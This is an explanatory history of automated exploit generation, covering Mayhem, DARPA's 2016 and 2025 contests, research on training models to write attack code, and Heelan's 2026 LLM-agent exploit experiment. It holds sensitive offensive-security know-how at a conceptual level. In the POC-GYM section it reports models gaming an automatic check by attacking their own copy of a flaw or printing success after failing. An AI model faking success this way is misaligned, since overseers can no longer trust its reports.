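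Mayhem produced exploits for 29 programs, 22 on Linux and 7 on Windows. Two of the flaws were new, and the team reported them to the developers. The fastest exploit took about two seconds and the slowest nearly four hours. For ten of the programs, including six of the seven on Windows, the team gave Mayhem an input that already crashed the program. This was much the same starting point as Heelan's 2009 system had, so these cases are weak evidence of Mayhem's ability to find flaws. Mayhem sometimes needed this help to succeed within the time limit. When the team gradually shortened the crashing input in a further test on six programs, removing a single character could eventually make Mayhem run out of time on most of them.

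Mayhem did not try to bypass ASLR or DEP, and Cha and colleagues said these defences would probably stop its exploits. They cited their group's separate work on adapting exploits to both defences but did not combine the two systems. Mayhem also could not handle programs whose concurrent tasks affect each other.

By 2014 the group was using Mayhem to sort bugs in Debian. In the smaller test, it produced four exploits, taking between half a second and 28 seconds for each. It failed on the fifth exploitable bug because the solver could not handle one condition in the formula. The researchers examined the condition by hand and found it unnecessary. Without it, Mayhem produced an exploit in less than five seconds.

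The researchers also found new exploitable flaws in media and network programs that an outsider could reach while they were writing *Automatic Exploit Generation*. But Mayhem still worked mainly on programs about the size of common Linux utilities. It typically could not get deep enough into programs as large as Internet Explorer and Adobe Reader to reach their flaws. According to *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques* (2017), Mayhem was later one of the winning systems in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA.

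### A narrow pattern of flaw

Heelan came to think that all these systems, including his own, rested on the same mistake. *Greybox Automatic Exploit Generation for Heap Overflows in Language Interpreters*, his blog post about his later doctoral thesis, describes their method as two steps. The system finds an input that corrupts a critical piece of memory, almost always on the stack, and then rewrites parts of that input to make an exploit. People seldom write real exploits for harder flaws this way. The exploit writer learns from the crashing input that a flaw exists, but often discards most of that input and builds a program with several stages, in which the flaw is only one component.

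One reason is that a crash may not contain the necessary information. The heap is the memory that a program hands out in blocks as it needs them. When a block overflows, the data next to it depends on what the program did earlier, so the exploit writer has to find other inputs that put something useful there. A recording of the crash doesn't show which inputs would do that. Vanegue and colleagues blamed such failures on "primitive modeling of the problem domain" and not on the solvers. A faster solver or a larger computer won't help if the formula leaves out how the input affects the arrangement of memory.

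Heelan had been much harsher in an earlier post about the 2011 paper. Avgerinos and colleagues had written that extending their system to heap overflows would be "straight-forward", and Heelan thought this showed that they did not understand the problem. They were more cautious in their 2014 article, writing that heap overflows on modern operating systems "pose difficult challenges".

He also rejected their claim that the system changed what untrained attackers could do. In the most basic class at Immunity, the security company where he worked, he had seen people who had never used a debugger (a tool for examining a running program) write exploits as good as the system's within a couple of days. The system therefore mostly did what beginners could soon learn to do themselves, and it did not work on the flaws that required an expert.

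This is a good argument about attackers, but it matters less for sorting bugs, where a tool that takes seconds is useful even if a student could do the same work in days. Heelan conceded that the paper might be a step in the right direction. In 2014 the team accepted that sceptics were right about the difficulty of scaling up and the lack of exploits for other kinds of flaw. They remained optimistic because such techniques could now find and exploit flaws in whole programs, whereas eight years earlier they could analyse only a single call to a library function.

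While finishing his 2009 prototype, Heelan noticed that each new kind of flaw required more programming to replace the human's part, and he began to think that a tool that assisted an expert might be better than one that worked alone. For his doctorate, he divided exploit writing into stages, each with its own automatic search, and let a person complete any stage that the software could not. He used methods similar to fuzzing instead of symbolic execution because they work better on large programs. He tested the resulting system, Gollum, on ten known heap overflows in the PHP and Python interpreters. It still did not handle ASLR, and he left operating-system kernels to other researchers.

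## Machines against machines: the DARPA contests of 2016 and 2025

By the time Heelan came to favour tools that leave room for a person, DARPA had already tested systems that worked without human help. It held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Seven computer systems found flaws in programs they had never seen, wrote exploits to prove the flaws were real, and patched their own copies of the programs. According to *CGC*, DARPA's page on the contest, more than 100 teams had entered, and the top three won $2 million, $1 million and $750,000.

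In *House Rules*, Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018) explain how they designed the scoring. In the qualifying round, each system had 24 hours to analyse 131 compiled programs, repair them and find inputs that crashed them. The final was capture the flag, a game that human hackers play at conferences. Each system ran its own copies of the same programs and had to keep them working while attacking its rivals' copies. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the final, lists 96 rounds over a little more than nine hours, though DARPA's page gives nearly twelve hours.

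### A simplified computer

The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA made for the contest. The 2020 paper *Pandora* describes it as a modified version of Debian Linux with its own program format and very little randomness. Programs took text as input and could ask the operating system for only seven services, such as reading data or obtaining memory, according to the 2017 paper *Rise of the HaCRS*. Avgerinos and colleagues had needed models of about 70 services for their 2011 system, so DECREE spared the teams a good deal of work. The programs themselves could still be complex, and they included text-based games, design software and web servers.

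A system could prove a flaw in two ways. It could crash a rival's program with pre-agreed values in two of the processor's registers (small stores inside the processor), including the one that determines which instruction runs next. This stood in for running an attacker's code. Or it could read four consecutive bytes from a block of secret data that changed each time the program started, which stood in for stealing a password or key. Both were much harder than just causing a crash, and a computer could check them. But neither required a payload, and the secret data was always at the same address.

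### Why patching could cost points

For each program in each round, a system's score was

100 × availability × security × evaluation

The availability score ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if a patched program failed its tests or used over 5 percent more time or memory than the original. The security score was 2 if no rival's attack on the program succeeded and 1 otherwise. The evaluation score measured attack, starting at 1 and rising to 2 if the system demonstrated the flaw against all six rivals.

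| What happened in the round, with availability at 1 | Score |
|---|---|
| Nobody broke in, and the system proved nothing | 200 |
| A rival broke in, and the system proved nothing | 100 |
| Nobody broke in, and the system proved the flaw against three rivals | 300 |
| Nobody broke in, and the system proved the flaw against all six | 400 |

In the round when a system installed a patch, its availability and score for that program were both 0. Price and colleagues wanted to imitate the harm of taking a real service offline. Over ten rounds, a system that never attacks anyone earns 2,000 points for an unpatched program if no rival can break in, and at most 1,800 if it patches the program. If a rival breaks in every round, the unpatched program earns 1,000, while a good patch installed at the start still earns 1,800. Patching therefore raised the expected score only if a rival was likely to have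 an exploit, which a system could not easily determine. Rivals could also download the patched version and search it for remaining flaws.

The scoring had effects its designers had not expected. They had thought teams would use network filters to block attacks, but most teams avoided filters for fear of slowing their programs down. One team wrote exploits that trapped a rival's program in an endless loop, which lowered the rival's availability and security scores.

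### Mayhem's win and the distance to real software

The winner was Mayhem, entered by ForAllSecure, a company that grew out of the Carnegie Mellon research. Mayhem won despite crashing more than halfway through the contest (Zurier, 2016, *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*). According to *the only winning move* (2016), a blog post analysing the published scores, it did nothing for about the last 30 rounds because it was taking too long to receive data. It still finished with 270,042 points out of a theoretical maximum of 568,800, while the runner-up had 262,036.

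The post also calculated that a hypothetical system that did nothing would have earned 258,500 points and come third. In 24 of the last 25 rounds, Mayhem scored exactly what this idle system would have, so it won on the lead it had built earlier. The calculation may overstate the idle system's score, because an exploit that failed against six patched rivals might have worked against the idle system's unpatched software.

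An idle system would have done well in the final because a flaw was penalised only if a rival exploited it, and rivals exploited few. In the qualifying round, the organisers had also tested every repair against attacks written by the programs' authors. They dropped this test in the final because they expected the programs to change too much for those attacks to keep working. Auto (2017) quoted figures from Chris Eagle, one of the scoring designers, in a mailing-list exchange. The organisers fielded 82 sets of programs, and the systems proved flaws in 20 of them. Most were stack overflows, which the 2011 system could already handle, and Eagle counted only one legitimate exploit of heap corruption. But at least five of the 20 sets contained flaws that their authors had not intended, so the systems were not just rediscovering planted flaws.

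DARPA (2016) announced that the victory made Mayhem the first machine invited to the human capture-the-flag tournament at the DEF CON hacking conference. The organisers adopted the Cyber Grand Challenge's format so that Mayhem could take part. It finished last, though at times it was ahead of some human teams. The best machine was therefore weaker than expert teams even on the kind of program it was built for.

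In DARPA's (2016) announcement on the day of the final, Mike Walker, who ran the programme, called the contest "clear proof of principle" for defence at machine speed. The evidence supports this for DECREE. For ordinary software, Heelan found gaps when he reviewed the contest's systems and earlier research in 2016. According to his post on his doctoral thesis, nobody was working on ASLR, browsers or operating-system kernels, and the contest's systems still tried to turn a crash into an exploit in a single step.

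### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's next contest of this kind, the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), used real software and encouraged teams to use language models. It ran from 2023 to 2025 in partnership with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study by organisers and competitors, describes the final in detail. Seven of the original 42 teams ran their systems for about 143 hours. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, wrote that human interaction was "strictly prohibited". Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

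The organisers planted 63 flaws in well-known open-source projects written in C and Java. The projects included the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark, which has 4.9 million lines of code. Most of the flaws were new but modelled on old n-days, so a language model could not recall the answer from its training text. Systems received the source code and, for the scored tasks, at least one harness, a small program that feeds inputs to part of a project. They had 12 hours for tasks that covered a whole project and six for tasks that covered only a recent change to the code.

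A proof of vulnerability earned up to 2 points and a patch up to 6. Systems also earned up to 1 point for judging whether a warning from another security tool was correct, and more for matching each proof to the right patch. Late submissions earned as little as half of their full value. The organisers multiplied a system's score on each task by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of its submissions on that task that were accurate. This hardly affects a system that is right 90 percent of the time but takes 13 percent from one that is right 40 percent of the time. The South Korean and American team Theori lost 16.3 points this way and would otherwise have finished second.

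| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

The figures for the final come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The semifinal's total and patching time are in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the slides that Carney, the programme manager, prepared for the award ceremony. Both percentages are shares of all the planted flaws. The systems patched 80 percent of the 54 flaws they found. The totals combine the work of every team, so a project that ran only one of the systems should expect lower figures. The semifinal used different software, so the year's improvement is hard to measure exactly.

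The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of them, six in C projects and 12 in Java projects, along with 11 patches. The maintainers of one project had found and fixed one of the 18 in parallel. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched. Many of the Java flaws on their list let an input exhaust a program's memory, which can be a serious nuisance on a server but doesn't give an attacker control.

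Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won with 392.8 points to Trail of Bits' 219.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to reliability. Wireshark's compiled files took up about a terabyte of disk space, which probably helped stop the second- and third-placed systems partway through. Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, kept scoring to the end. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a reliable system with ordinary fuzzing and a simple patching agent could have finished in the top three.

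### What language models added

Zhang and colleagues tested how many of the planted flaws fuzzing could find without a language model. They fuzzed each harness that led to a planted flaw three times, for up to six hours each time. Fuzzing found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, for a total of 34 out of 63. The contest systems together found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed.

They credit language models for most of these 22 because models were the most common addition to basic fuzzing. The inference is reasonable, but nobody ran the same systems with the models switched off. Fifteen of the 22 were in tasks that covered a recent code change. In those tasks, the difference between two versions showed where someone might have introduced a flaw, whereas the 2008 study had used it to locate a repaired one.

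Six of the seven teams used models to help the fuzzer. The model typically read the harness, worked out the kind of input the harness takes and wrote a short script to produce examples, which the fuzzer then altered. Five teams also had agents that looked for a flaw in the code and tried to write an input to trigger it. When an agent failed, the fuzzer often used its near misses as new starting points.

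The two methods have different strengths. If the photo viewer stored its captions in compressed form, random changes to a picture would usually produce a caption that the viewer could not decompress, so the fuzzer would rarely reach the overflow. A model can recognise the compression from the source code and write a script that compresses a 5,000-character caption. The contest's systems overcame obstacles such as compression, web-address encoding and complicated document formats, but they failed when a flaw lay behind several cryptographic steps in a row, because the models' small errors added up.

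Symbolic execution, the basis of the original Mayhem, had become marginal, and only Team Atlanta used a form of it to find flaws. *OSS-CRS* (2026), a project to adapt the contest's systems for everyday use, treats the symbolic-execution parts of Atlantis as auxiliary and removes them from two of its three bug-finding systems. Fuzzing remained central for every team. The teams spent $359,000 in the final, $82,000 of it on language models and the rest on computing.

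Trail of Bits came second with mid-priced models, which it used only where older tools did poorly. Theori gave its agents much more freedom and finished close behind. Since both systems stopped scoring early, their results don't show which approach is better.

### The cost per task

DARPA reported an average cost of about $152 per task and compared it with bug bounties, the rewards of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay people who report flaws. According to Carney's slides, a "task" was any successful proof, patch, verdict on a warning or matched set. If $152 is the total spending divided by the number of successes, there were nearly 2,400 successes. That is far more than the number of flaws, so the count must include many repeated answers.

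The systems patched 43 planted flaws, so the same $359,000 comes to about $8,300 per flaw. This overstates what a single user would pay, because seven teams were paying to do the same work. It also leaves out the cost of two years of development. Neither number is directly comparable to a bounty, which a company normally pays once, for a flaw it did not know about. Still, the spending was small for an analysis of 54 million lines of code.

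### Proof and repair instead of attack

The two contests used "proof of vulnerability" to mean different things. In 2016 a proof had to show control of the program or a leaked secret. In 2025 an input that made the program crash or misbehave was enough, even if it wasn't an exploit. The 86 percent therefore measures how many flaws the systems found. It doesn't measure how many they could have exploited, and it isn't comparable with the 20 of 82 program sets from 2016.

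The organisers weighted each type of answer by how much work it would save a developer. A patch saves the most. A maintainer can install a correct patch without first finding out whether the flaw is exploitable, which removes one of the defender's main reasons for writing exploits. Three teams submitted some patches without a proof.

But it is harder to check whether a patch is correct. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two simpler patching agents, one of them Anthropic's general coding tool Claude Code. Experts examined the patches that had passed every automatic test and rejected 38 percent of Claude Code's and 46 percent of the other agent's. One patch stopped an image library from crashing but made it produce the wrong colours along edges. Others cut off an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without fixing its cause. The contest's two leading systems did better,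 but 16 and 21 percent of their patches were wrong. A maintainer has to review every patch to catch these errors, which reduces the saving.

DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open-source software, which gives attackers the same tools for finding flaws. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the systems favour defenders because they also write patches. That advantage exists only for projects that review and install the patches. After the final, DARPA offered the teams another $1.4 million to work with the maintainers of important open-source software. By March 2026, the teams had found 83 more vulnerabilities, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

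## Models trained to write attack code, 2018 to 2026

While DARPA tested complete systems, several research groups tried to automate individual parts of exploit writing. They had programs search by trial and error or learn from examples, rather than spelling out every rule. Many of their reported success rates are high, but some are based on metrics that can also give a broken exploit a high score.

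### Arranging memory by trial and error

To exploit a heap overflow, the exploit writer first has to get something useful next to the block that overflows. Suppose the photo viewer keeps each caption on the heap, along with a small record that determines which code runs when someone clicks the picture. The writer wants the record directly after the caption. Users can't choose where a program puts data in memory, so the writer has to open, rename and close pictures until the right gaps appear and the right blocks fill them. Experts usually worked out the sequence by hand, after studying how the program allocates memory.

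*Automatic Heap Layout Manipulation for Exploitation* (Heelan, Melham and Kroening, 2018) describes Shrike, a system that automated this step for PHP, a language that many websites use. Shrike cut the tests written by PHP's developers into fragments, recorded what memory each fragment requested or released, and joined fragments at random into new programs. It ran each program, measured the distance between the two blocks, and stopped when the distance was right. It did not use failed attempts to guide later ones. Random search could still succeed because many arrangements are equally good. The pair can be anywhere in memory, and the order in which the gaps appear usually doesn't matter.

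The team paired three known flaws with ten possible targets, and Shrike solved 21 of the 30 cases. Its successes took an average of 571 seconds and 720,000 attempts. Shrike solved all 15 cases in which the fragments requested only the memory it needed. In the other 15, the fragments also requested extra memory, which could land between the two blocks, and Shrike solved six. These results are easy to trust because the distance between two blocks is either right or wrong. But the team assumed that the attacker knew the initial state of memory, which a network attacker usually doesn't, and that the program placed blocks without randomness.

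Shrike was a tool for experts, who wrote most of the exploit themselves and marked the places where the system should arrange memory. The team tested it on a PHP flaw that wrote a single zero byte past the end of a block, much like the glibc flaw that Evans had exploited in 2014. Shrike found a suitable arrangement in less than ten seconds, and the researchers built the rest of the exploit around it.

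For Gollum, his 2019 system, Heelan replaced the random search with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the attempts that bring the two blocks closest together and varies them. He wrote in *PhD Thesis* that the genetic algorithm performed far better but was more complicated to build. Gollum could also postpone the search by first assuming that memory was already in the right arrangement and checking whether an exploit would follow. It looked for a way to produce the arrangement only if one did, which avoided wasting time on arrangements that led nowhere.

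### Learning to attack a simulated website

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts its choices according to the rewards it receives. Erdődi, Sommervoll and Zennaro (2021), in *Simulating SQL Injection Vulnerability Exploitation Using Q-Learning Reinforcement Learning Agents*, applied it to a common website flaw. The site puts a visitor's text into a database query without checking it, so the visitor can change the query. To exploit the flaw, an expert has to probe the site, work out the form of the hidden query from the replies, and write text that extracts the data. The researchers hoped to shorten the probing.

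The learners trained on simulated attacks, each set up as a game with a new random database and query. They chose from a fixed list of 51 inputs, gaining ten points for retrieving a secret and losing one for every other attempt. Working through the list blindly would take about 25 tries on average. After a million games, the learners needed between four and five, which is close to the best possible.

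The result is modest because the researchers had already done most of the expert's work. The simulated site had one input field and filtered nothing, and the learner did not have to determine whether the field was vulnerable. The list of 51 inputs always contained the right answer. Erdődi and colleagues point out that two test inputs followed by at most five guesses would always be enough. A person who knew the set-up could write that rule in a few minutes, and it would also average a little under five tries. The experiment showed that a program could learn the rule by itself, but not that it could find one for a site whose structure nobody had described in advance.

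### Translating English into payloads

People usually write payloads in assembly language, in which each line is a single instruction to the processor. This gives them close control, but the work is slow and mistakes are easy to make. To speed it up, Liguori, Al-Hossami and colleagues at the University of Naples and the University of North Carolina at Charlotte trained models to turn English descriptions into such code (*EVIL*, 2021). The models learned from pieces of code paired with descriptions. An early version of the collection, *Shellcode_IA32* (2021), held 3,200 short pieces of assembly code from real payloads in public databases, each with an English description. *EVIL* also covered the Python programs that attackers use to disguise a payload from security software.

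In a larger test, Liguori, Al-Hossami and colleagues (2022), in *Can We Generate Shellcodes via Natural Language?*, reviewed their best model's output by hand and judged 93 percent of the pieces of code correct. Training had taken less than four hours, and each translation took less than a second. The model did worse on whole payloads. Of 30 that it had not seen in training, 21 would run and 16 had no mistakes. On average, 96 percent of the lines in a payload were right, but one wrong line usually ruins it. If the mistakes had fallen at random, only about a third of 25-line payloads would have had none. The model did better because its mistakes were concentrated in fewer payloads.

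The model saved the human writer only a modest amount of work. The user had to design the payload first, then describe it almost line by line, including which value to copy to which place. The researchers compared their method to a search engine for code that a developer can't recall, which seems about right. The model also did not help the user gain control of the program in the first place. A 2024 follow-up, *Enhancing AI-based Generation of Software Exploits with Contextual Information*, added that nobody had yet studied how well such generators performed on new inputs.

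Reading every line of generated code is slow, so researchers often score the code by how closely its text resembles a reference answer. Liguori, Improta and colleagues (2022), in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, compared 23 automatic scores with human judgement. They retrained their models on a larger collection and judged 53 percent of the assembly code the models produced correct. The automatic scores for the same code ranged from 17 to 87 percent, so the choice of score could have made the models look poor or excellent.

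The scores were sometimes high for wrong code and low for correct code. In one example, the correct code checked that a number was not zero, and changing one character made it check that the number was zero. A standard similarity measure still gave the wrong version 0.94 out of 1. The same measure gave only 0.31 to a correct answer that copied a value in a different way. Checking the code's syntax didn't help much either, since 72 percent of the wrong assembly code and 79 percent of the wrong Python code passed.

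### Willingness and skill

General language models need no special training to attempt an exploit, but they may refuse. Jin, Fu and Li (2025), in *Good News for Script Kiddies?*, measured models' willingness and skill separately. They rewrote five teaching exercises in software security so that a model could not simply recall the solutions. OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) cooperated 97 percent of the time, and Meta's Llama 3 cooperated 27 percent. No model solved any of the rewritten exercises.

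Lack of skill therefore limited these models more than refusal did. The researchers scored answers by counting errors against their own solutions, which could penalise an exploit that took a different route. This makes the complete failure slightly less certain than if they had run every answer. The finding soon became outdated, because later models write exploits for much harder targets.

In *PwnGPT*, Peng, Ye and colleagues (2025) divided the work among three parts of a system, which analysed the program, wrote the exploit and checked it. They tested the system on problems from hacking contests, in which players have to exploit a deliberate flaw in a small program. The share of completed exploits rose from 26.3 to 57.9 percent with OpenAI's o1-preview model and from 21.1 to 36.8 percent with GPT-4o. The gain is large, but all four percentages fit a set of just 19 problems, on which o1-preview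 would have gone from five solutions to eleven. People ran the exploits and scored the results, so the figures don't depend only on textual similarity. But contest problems are much smaller than real programs, and their designers make sure that a solution exists.

### Grading by another model

In the broadest comparison, *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (June 2026), Chen, Li and colleagues gave 17 language models public information about 68 known flaws and asked for an exploit for each in a single reply. Of these flaws, 46 let an outsider run code on the machine and 22 let an outsider reach files outside the permitted folder. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, scored each reply out of 26 by comparing it with a published exploit, without anyone running the code.

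OpenAI's o3 scored highest on the 46 flaws that allow code execution, with 16.96 points. GPT-5.2, which graded all the models including itself, came second with 16.12. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 14.37 and GPT-4o scored 7.09. Most models did much better when they received the flaw's entry in the main US vulnerability database as well as its identifier and basic description. Adding further advisories and related material from public code sites helped less.

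Only five of the 26 points were for targeting the right flaw in the right way. The rest were for qualities such as running reliably, avoiding damage, reporting success and having clear documentation. These are useful in a demonstration, but a model can earn some of these points without getting the attack right. A model's tendency to refuse may also have affected its score. GPT-5 got only 4.10 points, fewer than some very small models, and in the team's early tests it refused more than 82 percent of requests for exploits. The published averages exclude rejected answers, but an answer in which the model withheld the working part of the exploit could still have counted.

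Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model, which means they trained an existing model further on examples of one task. Their aim was a model that an organisation could run on its own computers, without sending sensitive details to an outside company. The examples covered more than 4,500 known flaws. The effect depended on the type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
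|---|---|---|
| Lets an outsider run code | 6.58 | 9.38 |
| Lets an outsider reach forbidden files | 13.53 | 10.18 |

The score in the first row rose 43 percent, but the marks for aiming at the right flaw rose by only 0.26, from 0.77 to 1.03 out of five. Avoiding damage contributed 0.87 and running reliably 0.72. This suggests that the small model learned more about what a good demonstration looks like than about how to attack a particular flaw.

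Its scores on the file flaws fell by a quarter. The researchers suggest that memorised patterns help in exploiting those flaws, while code-execution flaws require reasoning over several steps, which their examples had included. They didn't test this explanation. They acknowledge that models are biased and inconsistent judges, and recommend that future studies rely mainly on running the exploits and use a model's scores as a supplement.

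### Exploits that only look valid

Running the code is a better test, provided that the check tests for the right thing. *PoCGen* (Simsek, Eghbali and Pradel, 2025) combined a language model with tools that traced how data moved through JavaScript packages, and ran each candidate exploit to see whether it worked. The system produced exploits for 77 percent of the flaws in a public collection, at an average cost of two cents each. It also produced six exploits for recent flaws outside the collection. Five of the six now appear in the official reports on those flaws, which is good outside evidence that at least those five were genuine.

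Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *POC-GYM*, showed how easily such checks can go wrong. They gave three models the source code of Java programs and descriptions of 20 known flaws in them. A model could revise its answer up to ten times, using the results of each attempt. The system accepted an answer if it finished without an error and printed an agreed success message, which it was supposed to print only after confirming the attack had worked. In some tests, the model also received a possible path to the flaw, found by a program that analyses source code, and its answer had to reach the end of that path as well.

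The system accepted answers in 116 of 338 runs. The researchers reran these answers to check whether the parts of the program each one ran included the known location of the flaw. Only 65 reached the flawed code, covering 12 of the 20 flaws, while the other 51 (44 percent) did not. The table gives the number of flaws, out of 20, for which each model had at least one answer.

| Model | No path given: accepted | No path given: reached the flaw | Path given: accepted | Path given: reached the flaw |
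|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17 | 8 | 13 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 18 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Without a suggested path, the smallest model, gpt-oss-20b, had the most accepted answers but the fewest that reached the flaw. Suggested paths reduced false successes from 58 to 33 percent of accepted answers, though part of that improvement may come from an extra condition that only the runs with a path had to meet.

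Gezgin and colleagues checked the false successes by hand. In some, the model had written its own copy of the flaw and attacked that. For the photo viewer, this would mean writing a small viewer without the length check, overflowing it and reporting success. Other answers already contained the expected result, or printed the success message even after their own test had failed. One counted creating a file as an attack, although it used a normal feature available to anyone using the program. Sometimes the problem started with a description too vague to identify the flaw, or a suggested path that didn't lead to it.

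Even the figure of 65 is probably too high. Reaching the flawed code doesn't prove that anything harmful happened, since harmless input may routinely run the same code. A sounder test requires something that only a real attack could produce, such as the hidden secret in *ExploitGym*.

Running each answer on both the unpatched and patched programs would also catch many of the fakes. A model's own copy of a flaw works the same before and after the patch, because the patch doesn't affect it. A maintainer who tested a repair with such an answer would wrongly conclude that the repair had failed. An attacker would notice the problem sooner, because the exploit would do nothing to the target.

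## What an exploit costs with a language-model agent: Heelan's 2026 experiment

Unlike a model that answers in a single reply, an agent can keep trying, so its success depends partly on how many attempts someone pays for. Researchers testing agents therefore began to report a price per exploit, and one early figure was $8.80.

### The GPT-4 agent of 2024

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) built an agent around OpenAI's GPT-4 and tested it on 15 known flaws in open-source software, mostly in websites and website add-ons. The agent could use a browser, a command line and web search, and the program that ran it was 91 lines long. The researchers set up the vulnerable software on isolated machines and judged by hand whether each attack had worked.

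The GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87 percent) in at least one of five tries when it had their public descriptions. A single try succeeded 40 percent of the time. Nine other models and two open-source vulnerability scanners exploited none. Without the descriptions, the agent picked out the right flaw in five cases but exploited only one.

The average run cost $3.52, almost all of it for text that the agent read. At a 40 percent success rate, an exploit takes an average of 2.5 runs and costs $8.80. Fang and colleagues assumed that an expert would charge $50 an hour and need half an hour per flaw, which comes to $25, but they stressed that the human figures were rough estimates. Half an hour is far shorter than the median of 22 days in the BUSBY records, which suggests that these flaws were easy. The $8.80 also leaves out the work of checking the results. If an expert spent eight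 minutes checking each run, the saving would disappear.

The security researcher Chris Rohlf doubted that the agent had written the exploits. In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), he found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, which the agent could have found through web search. Most were a few lines long and linked from the main US vulnerability database. When he gave GPT-4 only the description of one flaw, it failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contain. Alex Bazhaniuk, chief technology officer of the security company Eclypsium, told The Stack that the paper about the agent "shows no real evidence."

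Fang and colleagues did not release the agent's prompt, code or outputs, so outsiders could not check whether it had copied anything. The test without descriptions doesn't show whether it did, because an agent that doesn't know which flaw to look for can't look up the exploit either. Rohlf's objection seriously weakens the claim that GPT-4 could write exploits. It also makes the price less impressive, since an attacker could have downloaded most of these exploits for free.

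Later systems attempted many more flaws at similar cost. CVE-Genie, presented in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025), rebuilt vulnerable software from public records and tried to demonstrate the flaw. It succeeded for 51 percent of 841 flaws, at $2.77 each, according to *FORGE* (2026), a paper on a comparable system. At least 110 attempts failed because the software could not be made to run, and another 198 because they reached a limit on time or cost. On a separate set of 40 critical flaws in web applications, the best success rate *FORGE* cites is 13 percent.

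An agent in *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) reproduced 56 of 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, at an average cost of $4 per case, or about $7 per success. But reproducing a flaw falls far short of taking control of the machine. For flaws in Java and JavaScript code, *A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Exploit Generation with Constraint-Guided Comprehension and Reflection* (2026) reports an average of $0.97 and about eight minutes.

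### More than 40 exploits for one flaw

Sean Heelan's next experiment avoided Rohlf's objection by using a flaw with no public exploit. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) describes how he set agents to work on a zero-day in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages. An agent he had built to look for vulnerabilities had found the flaw.

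Heelan built one exploit-writing agent on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and another on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and gave them six scenarios. The scenarios differed in which mitigations were on, what the agent could assume about the state of memory, and whether the exploit had to open a command window, write a file or connect to an attacker's server. The agents worked without human help and produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four.

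The agents could repeat their success under different conditions, but the total doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities they could handle, because all of these exploits used the same flaw. Heelan's 2019 system had not handled ASLR. In the hardest scenario of 2026, ASLR, DEP and several stricter defences were on, and Heelan had removed every function that QuickJS normally uses to reach files or the operating system. GPT-5.2 still wrote a given text to a file.

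Heelan ran each agent ten times, with a limit of 30 million tokens per run. A run with Opus 4.5 that used the full allowance cost about $30, so ten would cost about $300. The agents solved most of the scenarios in less than an hour. The hardest took GPT-5.2 a little over three hours, 50 million tokens and about $50. Heelan was running four agents at the time and put the true cost closer to $150. These figures exclude finding the flaw and Heelan's work setting up the experiment.

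heise online's *AI and Security* took the experiment more seriously than most claims about AI attacks because Heelan had published his code and explained its limits. It pointed out that a medium-sized criminal gang could afford to spend a thousand times as much as the hardest task had cost. It then suggested that attackers could build a stock of zero-day exploits for almost every device connected to the internet. One flaw in one small program is not enough evidence for that. Heelan made a narrower guess, that an agent could produce working exploits for many routers and cameras in under a week, but he had not tested it.

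### When money can replace skilled staff

Heelan expects that the limit on what a state or criminal group can do will soon be its "token throughput over time" rather than the number of hackers it employs. He calls this industrialisation. He isn't certain this will happen, but he thinks it better to prepare needlessly than to be caught unprepared.

Heelan's argument starts from the premise that an agent can search for a solution by itself, provided it has a copy of the target, suitable tools and enough skill to learn from failed attempts. Without that skill, an agent given more tokens only repeats its mistakes. His evidence is that he could solve harder scenarios by spending more, and that his budget ran out before he reached the models' limit.

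The agent also needs a fast, accurate verifier that doesn't involve a person. If an expert has to check each attempt, the number of experts still limits the number of attempts. With an automatic verifier, one person can start a hundred agents in the evening and look only at the successes in the morning.

Heelan adds the condition that the search can take place outside the victim's system. Someone attacking the photo viewer can install their own copy, crash it ten thousand times and send the victim only the picture that works. Exploit writing therefore suits this approach very well, since a failed attempt costs the attacker only tokens.

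Moving through a live network is different because the intruder has to learn about the network while inside it. A wrong move may alert the defenders, who can throw the intruder out and perhaps uncover the whole operation, and using more tokens can't undo that mistake. Heelan accepts that his experiment provides less evidence about breaking into a network, moving between its machines, keeping access and stealing data. His prediction about hackers in general is therefore partly speculative, although he notes that one hacking group had already tried to use Anthropic's models this way.

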